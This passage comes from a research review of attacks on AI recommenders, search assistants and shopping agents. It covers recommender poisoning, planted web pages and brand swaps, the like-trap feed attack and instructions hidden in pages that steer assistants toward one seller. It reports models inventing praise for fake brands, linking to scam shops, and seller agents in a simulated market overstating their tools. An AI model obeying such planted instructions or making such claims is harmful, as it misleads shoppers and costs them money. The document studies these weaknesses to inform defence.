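Outsiders do not normally know which language model a shop uses or what instructions (the prompt) the shop gives it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. Their attacker sees 20% of the user histories, can send the recommender a limited number of queries and opens fake accounts equal to 2% of its users. A language model proposes instructions that might produce the observed choices and keeps improving the best ones. The attacker uses the resulting instructions to train a small copy of the recommender. This copy helps the attacker choose new product titles and histories for the fake accounts, which poison the recommender's training data.

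The attack was on SPRec, a recommender that runs on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. For Amazon beauty products, the attack used about 800 fake accounts and raised the share of users with a target in their top ten recommendations from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about 4 to about 16 of the 40,226 users.

The gains elsewhere were similar in size. On Steam, a target item was in the top 50 for about 49 of 29,876 users, up from 25. On the book site Goodreads, the number rose from zero to about 4 of 6,031, and no user had a target item in the top ten. A much simpler attack that only inserts punctuation into titles did equally well on the Goodreads top 50.

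Secrecy seems to protect a recommender better than a fourfold increase suggests, at least when almost nobody has bought the target product. TextFooler gave beauty products a sixfold gain in RecFormer but slightly reduced their top-ten rate in SPRec when Zhao and colleagues used it alone. The two tests used different recommenders and different kinds of target products, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from secrecy.

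### An agent that shapes its own feed

Recommenders also learn from how users respond, and some users now let AI agents run their social media accounts. In September 2026, Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, described an attack that uses an agent's own likes to fill its feed with planted posts. They tested it in a simplified version of OASIS, a simulated social network, where each post p gets a score for user u:

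score(u, p) = sim(u, p) × (1 + average similarity of p to the user's recent likes)

Here sim(u, p) measures how closely the post matches the user's profile. Suppose an ordinary post matches at 0.80 and a planted one at 0.70. Before the agent likes anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. The agent then likes several earlier planted posts, which have a similarity of 0.95 to the new planted post and 0.60 to the ordinary one. The ordinary post now scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28 and the planted one 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37, so the planted post ranks higher even though it matches the user's profile less closely.

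The attacker publishes all the planted posts at once, in five stages that move gradually further from the user's profile. Likes for one stage help to bring in the next. Under simplified assumptions, Xing and colleagues derive a lower limit for this process. If σ is the profile match of the lowest-ranked ordinary post that still qualifies for the feed, a planted post needs a match of at least:

σ / (2 − σ²)

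If σ is 0.80, the limit is about 0.59, so the attack cannot bring in posts that have nothing to do with the user.

The researchers mixed 200 planted posts with 2,000 ordinary ones and ran the simulation for 50 user profiles. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Six language models took the agent's role, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Posts from the last stage first made up half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts reached the top 100 only because of earlier likes, since they matched the profile too weakly to qualify otherwise.

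Some drift would happen anyway, because the simulation removes posts the agent has liked, and weaker matches move up. But when the researchers gave likes more weight in the score, posts from the later stages appeared sooner, which supports their explanation.

The attack worked even when the agents did not prefer the planted posts. GPT-5.4 liked 7% to 11% of the planted posts, depending on how the researchers had written them, and 6% of well-matched ordinary posts. GPT-5.4-nano liked both kinds at similar rates, but its feed still filled with planted posts.

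The attacker needs to know the user's biography. Xing and colleagues also left other users and the popularity and age of posts out of their simulation, all of which could interrupt the feedback on a real network. They repeated the test with OpenClaw, an agent people already use, and planted posts again took up much of the feed. That feed was also simulated. A shopping agent could fall into the same loop if a shop recommends products similar to those the agent recently clicked on.

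### From test data to working shops

These effects are unlikely to be the same size in a large shop. Seven fake accounts were 0.5% of the users in the musical instruments data, but 0.5% of 10 million customers is 50,000 accounts, about three times the membership of an average Facebook review group. Products that have many honest ratings also seem harder to promote. RAGAN had the least effect on the Yelp data, which had about 23 reviews per business, twice as many as the Amazon data had per product. But a large shop also sells many obscure products with only a few reviews each, and the small datasets may be fairly realistic for those.

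The recommenders tested are mostly old or small. Only the agents in Xing and colleagues' simulation are close to the current state of the art, and they simulated users rather than recommenders. A stronger model might ignore a strange title that misled RecFormer, or it might respond to subtler wording. Shops also combine several recommenders and update them often, so wording that works on one version may fail on the next.

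Yang and colleagues cite successful experimental attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and reports from Amazon, Sony and eBay that they had suffered such attacks. This evidence suggests that fake profiles are a problem outside the laboratory, but it does not show how much exposure a product can gain today, or how well item-text attacks work on a live LLM-based recommender.

However, overall accuracy is calculated the same way for 1,000 users or 100 million, so a shop cannot take stable accuracy as evidence that nobody is manipulating its recommendations. A shop can measure its own exposure directly, and Oh and colleagues intended their full-access test for platforms that want to estimate the worst case. Even that test may underestimate it, because with one of their two text generators, the attacker with limited access moved books further up in HybridMF than the attacker with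 full access did.

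## Search assistants that read planted web pages

A shop's recommender can promote only products in the shop's catalogue, but a search assistant draws on the web and can recommend products that do not exist. On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated this on its annual consumer rights programme with an invented health-tracking wristband, the Apollo-9.

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes the demonstration. A marketing insider bought a program from an online shop and entered invented features for the Apollo-9 wristband. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, with made-up customer comments and a rating that put the Apollo-9 first in its industry, and published two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9, and it repeated the articles' claims. Over the next three days he published 11 more, including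 fake expert reviews and testimonials. When he then asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product, two assistants listed the Apollo-9 prominently.

Answers to questions that name the Apollo-9 are much easier to manipulate, because the planted articles are the only pages about it. In answers to general questions, the Apollo-9 competes with real wristbands, and the insider got it recommended there only after three days and 13 articles. Luo and Chen merge the two results when they summarize the broadcast as showing a fake brand reaching the top recommendations within hours. CCTV did not name the assistants, and its demonstration does not give a success rate because a televised demonstration shows the attempts that worked.

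According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), the wristband's invented features included absurd ones such as "quantum-entanglement sensors", and an assistant recommended it to ordinary users in the days around the broadcast. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says the broadcaster's reporters invented the wristband, while China Media Project (2026) says an insider did so at CCTV's request.

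### Honest and deceptive optimisation

Companies sell this service openly. The manager of one GEO firm told the reporters that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get clients into the top three on any AI platform. The broadcast did not test this sales claim. He also said that assistants compare sources, so a client needs several sources that seem to agree. Caixin Global (2026) reports that manipulated answers can also mislead investors.

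Generative engine optimization (GEO) is honest when it makes true information easier to find, and deceptive when a page misstates the facts or hides who wrote it. Some cases are less clear because every sentence on the page could be true. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* gives the example of a brand that secretly publishes a list of the ten best products and gives its own the most attention.

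The same article describes an economic model by the marketing researchers Liao, Ke and Xu. In their model, an AI system recommends any product with enough favourable text, and buyers then check the quality themselves. Allowing companies to publish promotional text harms buyers if the low-quality products are very poor, but can help them if those products are only mediocre, because it brings attention to good products that few people have written about. This result depends on buyers checking quality, which shoppers don't do if they order straight from the assistant's answer.

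### Swapping brands in saved search results

Luo and Chen built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how often planted text works. It edits saved copies of real web pages, so no one has to publish fake ones. They chose 225 products and local services in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each, they ran a Chinese web search and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three, they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and left the address, rank and surrounding text unchanged. Each of 12 models then read the ten pages and recommended five brands.

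The researchers also ran a smaller test with English pages about phones, skincare and restaurants. The table compares each model's fooled rate on these pages with the averages for the three matching Chinese categories.

| Model | All 15 categories, Chinese | Invented brand listed first | Three categories, Chinese | Three categories, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 5% | 22% | 60% |
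| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 11% | 44% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 16% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 16% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 17% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 21% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 22% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 32% | 56% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 30% | 67% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 25% | 56% | 50% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 45% | 71% | 80% |
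| Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning | 74% | 53% | 80% | 73% |

In the main test, models were fooled 43% of the time on average. Of the 1,154 fooled answers, 99% included the invented brand in the numbered list of recommendations rather than mentioning it only as a warning. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

Gemini 3 Flash did best in Chinese, but its rate nearly tripled in English. Each model was tested only 30 times in English, so the margin of error is as high as 18 percentage points, but that is too small to explain the increase. Every model's rate was at least 40% in English. A ranking based on the Chinese results would therefore be a poor guide for someone shopping in English.

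### One altered page or several

Luo and Chen varied the number of altered pages in a smaller test. It covered 45 electronics and home appliance products and the six publicly downloadable models in the table above (Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Ministral).

| Altered pages among the ten | Average fooled rate | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top result) | 13% | 2% | 27% |
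| 2 | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 62% | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% | 100% |

A single page fooled four of these six models in only 2% to 11% of tests, so the paper's title, *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, fits the other two much better. In any position below the top result, the page fooled the models in only 1% to 4% of tests on average. Luo and Chen did not run this test on the Gemini, GPT or Claude models, or on restaurants, where the rates would probably be higher.

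Altered pages reinforce each other. Altering all of the top three pages fooled models 36% of the time, while the single-page results would predict about 18% if each page had an independent chance of fooling a model. This fits the GEO manager's claim that assistants look for agreement between sources.

In Luo and Chen's searches, user-written pages were the first result over half the time and appeared in the top three in 74% of searches. Such pages matter outside shopping too. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research in which they supplied about 30% of the citations in AI search answers to political questions.

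### Why restaurants are easier to fake than phones

The average fooled rate was 23% for phones and computers, 30% for home appliances, 60% for food supplements and 82% for restaurants. Luo and Chen's explanation is that models resist better when they already know the real brands. To test this, they asked six models to name five brands of each product without any web pages, then measured how well the lists matched. For two lists A and B, the agreement is the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

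J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, two models that share four of their five phone brands have an agreement of 4/6 = 0.67, while two that share only one of five restaurants have an agreement of 1/9 = 0.11. Categories with higher agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories.

Repetition could also explain much of the pattern. For phones and computers, the ten pages had 6.8 different leading brands on average, so a real brand often led on several pages. For restaurants, the average was 9.1, so almost every page led with a different restaurant. An invented restaurant that leads on three pages is therefore probably the most repeated name in the input, and a model that only counted mentions would recommend it.

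Luo and Chen's closer analysis of four models supports this. The number of different real brands on the pages (average correlation 0.69) predicted the fooled rate slightly better than the model's own brand knowledge (−0.57). The two measures overlap, so these data cannot fully separate them. Altering only one page would remove the advantage of repetition, but they did that only for electronics and appliances.

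Relying on known brands also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models favoured global brands over local ones. A model with no information about either has little basis for distinguishing a restaurant that opened last month from an invented one.

### Reasoning and invented praise

Luo and Chen conclude that the intermediate reasoning many models write out before answering makes them more vulnerable. When they switched it off, the fooled rate fell from 57% to 39% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 80% to 72% for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

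The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main test, the same two models had lower fooled rates on the same products, at 46% and 73%. With those rates as the baseline, switching off reasoning would lower them by 7 and 2 percentage points instead of 18 and 9. Both models are also small, and the researchers could not run the same comparison on the Gemini, GPT or Claude models.

In an apparently contrary result, a model's reasoning was about six times as long when it mentioned the invented brand without recommending it as when it was fooled. Luo and Chen take this as a sign that sustained scrutiny catches the fake. However, a longer text is more likely to mention any given brand, so selecting the answers that mention this one also selects longer answers. The sixfold difference therefore probably overstates the benefit of thinking longer.

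Fooled models also added their own praise. In answer to a question about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended an invented brand called Langyu. Claude described it as often recommended in technical communities, and DeepSeek described it as often the first choice in reviews and user forums. None of the three altered pages contained these claims.

Phrases like these, which suggest that many people approve of a product, were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers where the model was fooled as in the others. A shopper who reads them there is led to believe that many people recommend a product nobody has ever used. The model may have taken some of the praise from the seven unaltered pages, where it described real brands, and attached it to the wrong name.

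### What the saved pages leave out

FORGE begins after the search engine has already returned the altered pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) makes this criticism of GEO research in general: most tests assume that a page stays in the model's input after somebody rewrites it, without checking whether a search engine would still retrieve it. The chance that a planted page fools a shopper depends on both steps. If a_r is the chance that the page appears at rank r, and f_r is the fooled rate at that rank, the overall chance is:

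a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₁₀f₁₀

On average, a planted page fooled the six downloadable models about 13% of the time when it was the top result and 2% when it appeared lower down. At those rates, if a planted page about a cordless vacuum cleaner ranked first in 5% of searches and lower in another 20%, it would fool a model in about 1% of all searches (0.05 × 13% + 0.20 × 2%). Luo and Chen call their results lower bounds because they did not look for the most effective wording. That description is reasonable for cases where the model has already received the page, but the success rate over all searches could be much lower.

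Swapping brands also gives the invented product an unusual advantage because it removes a real competitor from the page. To measure this effect, the researchers left the real brands in place and added a promotional paragraph to each of the top three pages. On a subset of 75 products, the average fooled rate was 38% with swapped brands and 25% with added paragraphs. The rate fell from 19% to 0% for GPT-5.4 and from 47% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

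Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with the added paragraph. Gemini's rate rose from 35% to 68%, and Claude's rose from 41% to 61%. The surviving competitors may not fully explain the average difference, because the invented brand also appears less often in a single added paragraph than on a page where it replaces every mention of a real brand.

Complete fake articles worked best, with an average fooled rate of 78%, although they were given the search ranks of the pages they replaced. A real seller could post a paragraph in a popular forum thread, but a new article would have to reach the top of the results first. Luo and Chen also tried four defences, and none solved the problem.

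### A second test with a different ranking

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models and got a very different ranking. They used 44 English questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and put false entries in a list of ten search results. Each model faced six kinds of false content per question, 264 attacks in total, and could search again before answering. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's product.

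The attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares the four models that appear in both studies. Its last two columns give the success rates when the top three results all supported the false product, either independently or by citing each other.

| Model | FORGE, Chinese | FORGE, English | Three separate sources | Three sources citing each other |
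|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 50% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 87% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 60% | 73% | 66% |

Language explains part of the disagreement, since the two Gemini models are the most vulnerable of the four when the pages are in English. It does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled in 47% of FORGE's English tests but in none of Chen and colleagues' attacks. One possible reason is that FORGE asks for five brands, so a model can fill the last place with one it doubts. Models may also be more careful with questions about health and money, and being able to search again may have helped them.

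The studies also disagree about whether a planted page's rank matters. Chen and colleagues found that planted pages succeeded more often when there were more distinct sources, regardless of rank, and that repeating the same source did not help. One possible reason for the disagreement is that they wrote each false page to support a particular product, whereas FORGE changed only a name on an ordinary page. Until somebody tests both kinds of page in the same system, it is unsafe to assume that planted pages matter only at the top of the search results.

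A model that resists false products may also reject real ones. In a separate test on add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine agent software OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases that contained no false content. GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended a false product in the main test, but in the add-on test, GPT-5.4-mini and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted an invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases when several sources supported it.

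Luo and Chen tested 12 models but not their successors. Chen and colleagues did include the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the attacks fooled 26% of the time, only slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash.

### Planted pages on the live web

Both benchmarks skip the step in which a search engine has to find the page. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) included that step by testing on the live web. It studied data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable information online. The researchers created 56 data voids in five subject areas and published one page for each. They then put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

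The planted page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines. If the three kinds of site were equally common in the test, the rate was only about 8% for new sites that search engines had to find unaided, so being found is a real obstacle for the cheapest pages. Skeptical questions made only a slight difference. About 27% of the answers that cited a planted page or used its content included a warning.

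These figures are not directly comparable with fooled rates, because a link counted as a success even if the assistant recommended nothing. The questions also used the attacker's chosen terms. In Guerra and colleagues' example, a parent reads about an invented supplement in a forum and asks an assistant whether it is safe, which is like asking about the Apollo-9 by name.

Marketers have run smaller tests with invented companies. In July 2026, Deana Burke spent $11.25 on a web address for a deodorant brand called Morrowen, according to *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. She built a three-page site and published one blog post. She used no fake reviews.

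In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes a test with an invented paperweight company, Xarumei. He first gave the company a website, then later added an official FAQ and planted three false stories elsewhere that contradicted the FAQ and each other. ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company beside five real ones in simulated search results, without publishing anything.

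| Invented company | Who ran the test | Queries | Repeated or recommended the fake | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrowen | Deana Burke, marketer | 4 narrow and 13 general | ChatGPT with web search, in all 4 narrow queries | ChatGPT in the 13 general queries; Claude and Gemini in every query |
| Xarumei | Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools | 56 per assistant, before and after planting | Perplexity, Grok 4, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's AI Mode | ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 in over 93% of answers; Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
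| Unnamed company in simulated results | Fractl, marketing agency | Repeated runs on nine models | Six models in 94% to 100% of runs, two others less often or with caveats | Claude Fable 5 |

Burke asked ChatGPT four narrow questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, the subject of one of her pages. It put Morrowen first every time, once ahead of a real brand backed by clinical studies. It never mentioned Morrowen when she asked general questions, such as which deodorant is best. If the type of question made no difference, there would be a 1 in 2,380 chance that all four mentions fell on the four narrow questions, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck even in such a small test.

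An invented brand faces strong competition when users ask general questions. Dataiads reports that before planting anything, Burke asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for product recommendations about 8,700 times, and that one brand, Native, appeared in 81% of the deodorant answers. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that other models also recommended the invented brand, Morrowen, which conflicts with the more detailed account of Claude and Gemini.

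The Xarumei test measured whether assistants repeated false details, not whether they recommended the company to someone who had not heard of it. Its questions contained false premises, such as a celebrity endorsement that never happened. After Makosiewicz planted false stories about the company, Gemini and Perplexity repeated false details in 37% to 39% of their answers. The most effective story was a supposed investigation that exposed some of the other lies and added new ones. Gemini's earlier answers expressed doubt that Xarumei existed, but its later answers gave the name of an invented founder and the size of her staff.

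Makosiewicz rated ChatGPT highly because it cited the official page of Xarumei, an invented company, in 84% of its answers, but that page was also fiction. He criticised Claude for ignoring the site, although Claude correctly answered that Xarumei did not exist. An assistant that always trusts official pages would protect a real company from rumours, but it would also accept an invented company's description of itself.

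Fractl's high rates have the same limitation as FORGE, because every model received the invented company in its input. They would also mean little if the question asked for a long list, since a model that repeated all six names would score 100%. Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. In any of these tests, a single answer that leaves out an invented brand is therefore weak evidence that the assistant would never name it.

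BBC reporter Thomas Germain, who planted a claim about himself, also relied on a subject with no competing pages. In about 20 minutes, he invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. ChatGPT and Gemini were among the assistants that repeated the claim, while Claude reportedly did not, according to The Donut (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, still repeated the claim after news articles had exposed it.

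### Scam shops in chatbot answers

In the cases above, testers invented the products and shoppers had little to lose, but assistants also send people to sites that take their money. Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested this in September 2026 by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. It collected 2,265 answers from each assistant.

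Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers with a risky site, and Perplexity in 2%.

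According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), Podqi examined 4,437 sites and classed 718 as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive addresses. Shoppers can't lose money at an inactive address now, but a scammer could register it later. Podqi chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates for ordinary shopping questions may be lower. It also sells protection against the problem it measured.

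The type of question mattered here too. Risky sites appeared in 6% of answers about where to buy a brand, but in 16% of answers about its regional websites. About 40 of the brands had no regional shops, so when a question asked for their regional websites, a fake with a country name in its address had no genuine site to compete with.

The collapse of a real shop can create the same opportunity. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, did not keep a separate website for it. People kept searching for the brand, and the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to copies of the old website. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that these sites took orders and stole payment details but delivered nothing. Ask Silver also found links to copies of the website of Dunelm, a furnishings retailer that was still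 trading.

Ask Silver suspected that somebody had poisoned the data behind ChatGPT's language model. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them through web search rather than learning about them in training. If so, OpenAI could block these sites without retraining the model, but would have to find each new copy separately.

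## Sales claims and hidden instructions aimed at shopping agents

Sellers can influence a shopping agent without fake reviews or planted pages, because the agent also reads their product listings. The agent treats a claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" as evidence that the product is better and still follows the shopper's request, whereas a hidden instruction works as a command.

### What a sales claim is worth in dollars

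The usual test adds a claim to one of two equal products and counts how often the agent picks that product. If two claims win nearly every time, the count cannot show which is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured the strength of claims in money. They showed a model two sets of headphones with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's.

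The price-equivalent of a claim is the premium at which the model picks the product only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the claim at premium g:

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

Each product carried the claim in half of the trials and came first in half of them, because many models favour one position.

The main model in the audit was OpenAI's GPT-4o. At equal prices, it picked the headphones described as the best-selling model, "chosen by over 10,000 customers", in all 144 trials. It still picked them more than half the time at a 12% premium, but less than half the time at 18%. The researchers drew a straight line between those two results and estimated that the share would fall to half at a premium of 12.9%. For $130 headphones, that is about $17, so the seller could charge $147 and still win half of the choices.

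With each of six added sentences, GPT-4o chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the sentences' effects were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the six, a neutral factual sentence, had an effect equivalent to only 2%. When two products are otherwise identical, almost any extra text can break the tie, so winning at equal prices is weak evidence of influence.

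The table gives price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price. It includes only models that, given two identical products, almost never chose the one that cost 10% more. The model Jev returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
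| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models differ so much that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several of the other models are also old, so these percentages may not apply to the agents people use now.

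A high price-equivalent can also mean that a model is not very sensitive to price. In a simple account of the choice, the price-equivalent is the claim's effect on the choice divided by the model's sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products with claims at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. Its results therefore don't show that the claims were especially persuasive.

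The exact percentages are also uncertain. For the claim of 10,000 customers, results ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and rewording the shopper's request changed the results for strong claims by up to 8 points. The order of the social-proof claims from weak to strong stayed the same.

### Ratings, badges and familiar names

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents in a more realistic setting. Their software, ABxLab, changes web pages before an agent sees them. Agents running on 17 models compared two similar products in a simulated shop and put one in the cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product page.

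Fourteen of the 17 models were 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had a higher rating, although the ratings differed by at most half a star out of five. Among 30 people given the same choices, the effect was 5 points and could have been due to chance. Cherep and colleagues conclude from a further test that even modest differences can trigger the preference and that larger ones add little. If so, fake reviews that raise a vacuum cleaner's average rating by 0.12 stars might decide an agent's choice, even if few shoppers would notice the change.

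The added lines affected agents most when the products differed little in other ways. When ratings and prices were equal, the lines raised a product's chance of being chosen by 53 percentage points with GPT-5 and 56 points with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper says that agents were more susceptible than people on every measure, but the human participants saw only products with their original ratings and prices. For those products, the lines shifted people's choices by about 10 points and GPT-5's by 13, while the effect on nine of the 17 models was smaller than the effect on people.

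The most effective claim was that the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-testing site, which an agent with web access could check on Wirecutter's own pages. The next most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a good reason to choose a product if the offer is real. The average effect therefore combines persuasion with offers that would benefit the shopper. The results also depended heavily on the shopper's stated preferences. Expert endorsements had almost no effect on agents told that the user distrusted experts, while agents told that the user valued experts almost always chose the endorsed product.

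Models also respond to the name attached to a text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 mostly small models equivalent content under different source names. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. Others were harder to justify, since models often treated a source's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted brand's name or web address.

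### When following a claim is a mistake

A person might reasonably pay more for a product that 10,000 customers have chosen, so a positive price-equivalent does not prove that an agent chose badly. The clearest mistake in the headphone audit was GPT-4o's response to two descriptions of the same return rate. It would accept a premium of about 22% for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers over one described as returned by one in ten.

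A sales figure can be useful information only if it is true. Buecheler and colleagues treated every sales claim as true for the test without checking any, and they did not tell the models whether the claims were true. Both products had the same number of customer ratings, which is a rough guide to sales, so the listing gave some reason to doubt that one was far more popular.

An agent that cannot check a claim has to consider how often sellers lie. Let π be the share of products that really have more than 10,000 customers, and suppose that all of their sellers advertise it. Let φ be the share of the other products whose sellers make the same claim falsely. The chance that a given claim is true is:

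π / (π + (1 − π)φ)

Suppose 10% of vacuum cleaners have that many customers, and a shopper would pay $17 more for one that does. If 5% of the other sellers lie, a claim is true 69% of the time and is worth about $12 compared with a product that makes no claim. If half of them lie, the claim is true 18% of the time and is worth about $3. If all of them lie, every product carries the claim, so it doesn't help the shopper choose. An agent that always pays $17 more will overpay wherever false claims exist. The claim should lose value as more sellers learn that it works.

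*Toolflation* (2026) describes a similar result in a simulated market, where AI agents sold data-collection tools and rewrote the tools' descriptions. The agents were told only to compete, but every model that played the seller came to claim more than the tools could do. One model's claims went so far beyond the sellers' own evidence that the buyers ended up choosing tools by their position in the list.

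Agents also tend to choose by position, which is no safer. In the headphone audit, GPT-4o picked the first option in 56% of all trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the added sentence had little effect. When ratings and prices were equal, most of the models in ABxLab favoured the product they viewed second. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for restaurants and building contractors, also found that agents tended to accept early offers. Most contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, however many they could see.

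### Instructions hidden in web pages

A seller is entitled to call its vacuum cleaner the best, but it has no authority to decide which one a shopper's agent buys. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) bases its definition of prompt injection on this lack of authority.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) introduced "preference manipulation attacks", which make a model favour one seller over its competitors. They created 50 web pages for invented products and news sites, and some of the pages contained instructions hidden from human visitors. They then asked two working search assistants, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to choose among the pages.

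When an invented camera competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without a hidden instruction and 59.4% of the time with one. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. When two invented cameras competed, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the one with the instruction as its rival. Bing had recommended both every time before the attack, so the instruction worked by making Bing leave the rival out of its answer.

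An instruction on one page could promote a different page. In a test with invented news sites, text on an unrelated page made Bing cite only the attacker's chosen site in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of the successful attempts, Bing's answer did not mention the page containing the instruction, so a user who checked the cited sources would not have found it.

Nestaas and colleagues told the assistants which website to search, because their pages would not have appeared in ordinary results. Like Luo and Chen's test of altered search results, this did not test whether a manipulated page would reach the model. In a small test without that help, the researchers put an instruction on their laboratory's page on GitHub, a software-sharing site. The page already ranked highly in searches for the laboratory, and both assistants then described it as the most reliable source about the laboratory. The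 researchers reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protections, so these success rates do not describe today's assistants.

They also found that the boundary between an attack and ordinary marketing is unclear. When a page's praise closely matched the wording of the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise. Matching customers' search terms is also an accepted way to make a page easier to find.

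### Why every seller loses when all of them attack

In another test, Nestaas and colleagues varied how many of four competing sellers used hidden instructions, from none to all four. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many of the others did. But when all four attacked, the assistant recommended each product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several attacks.

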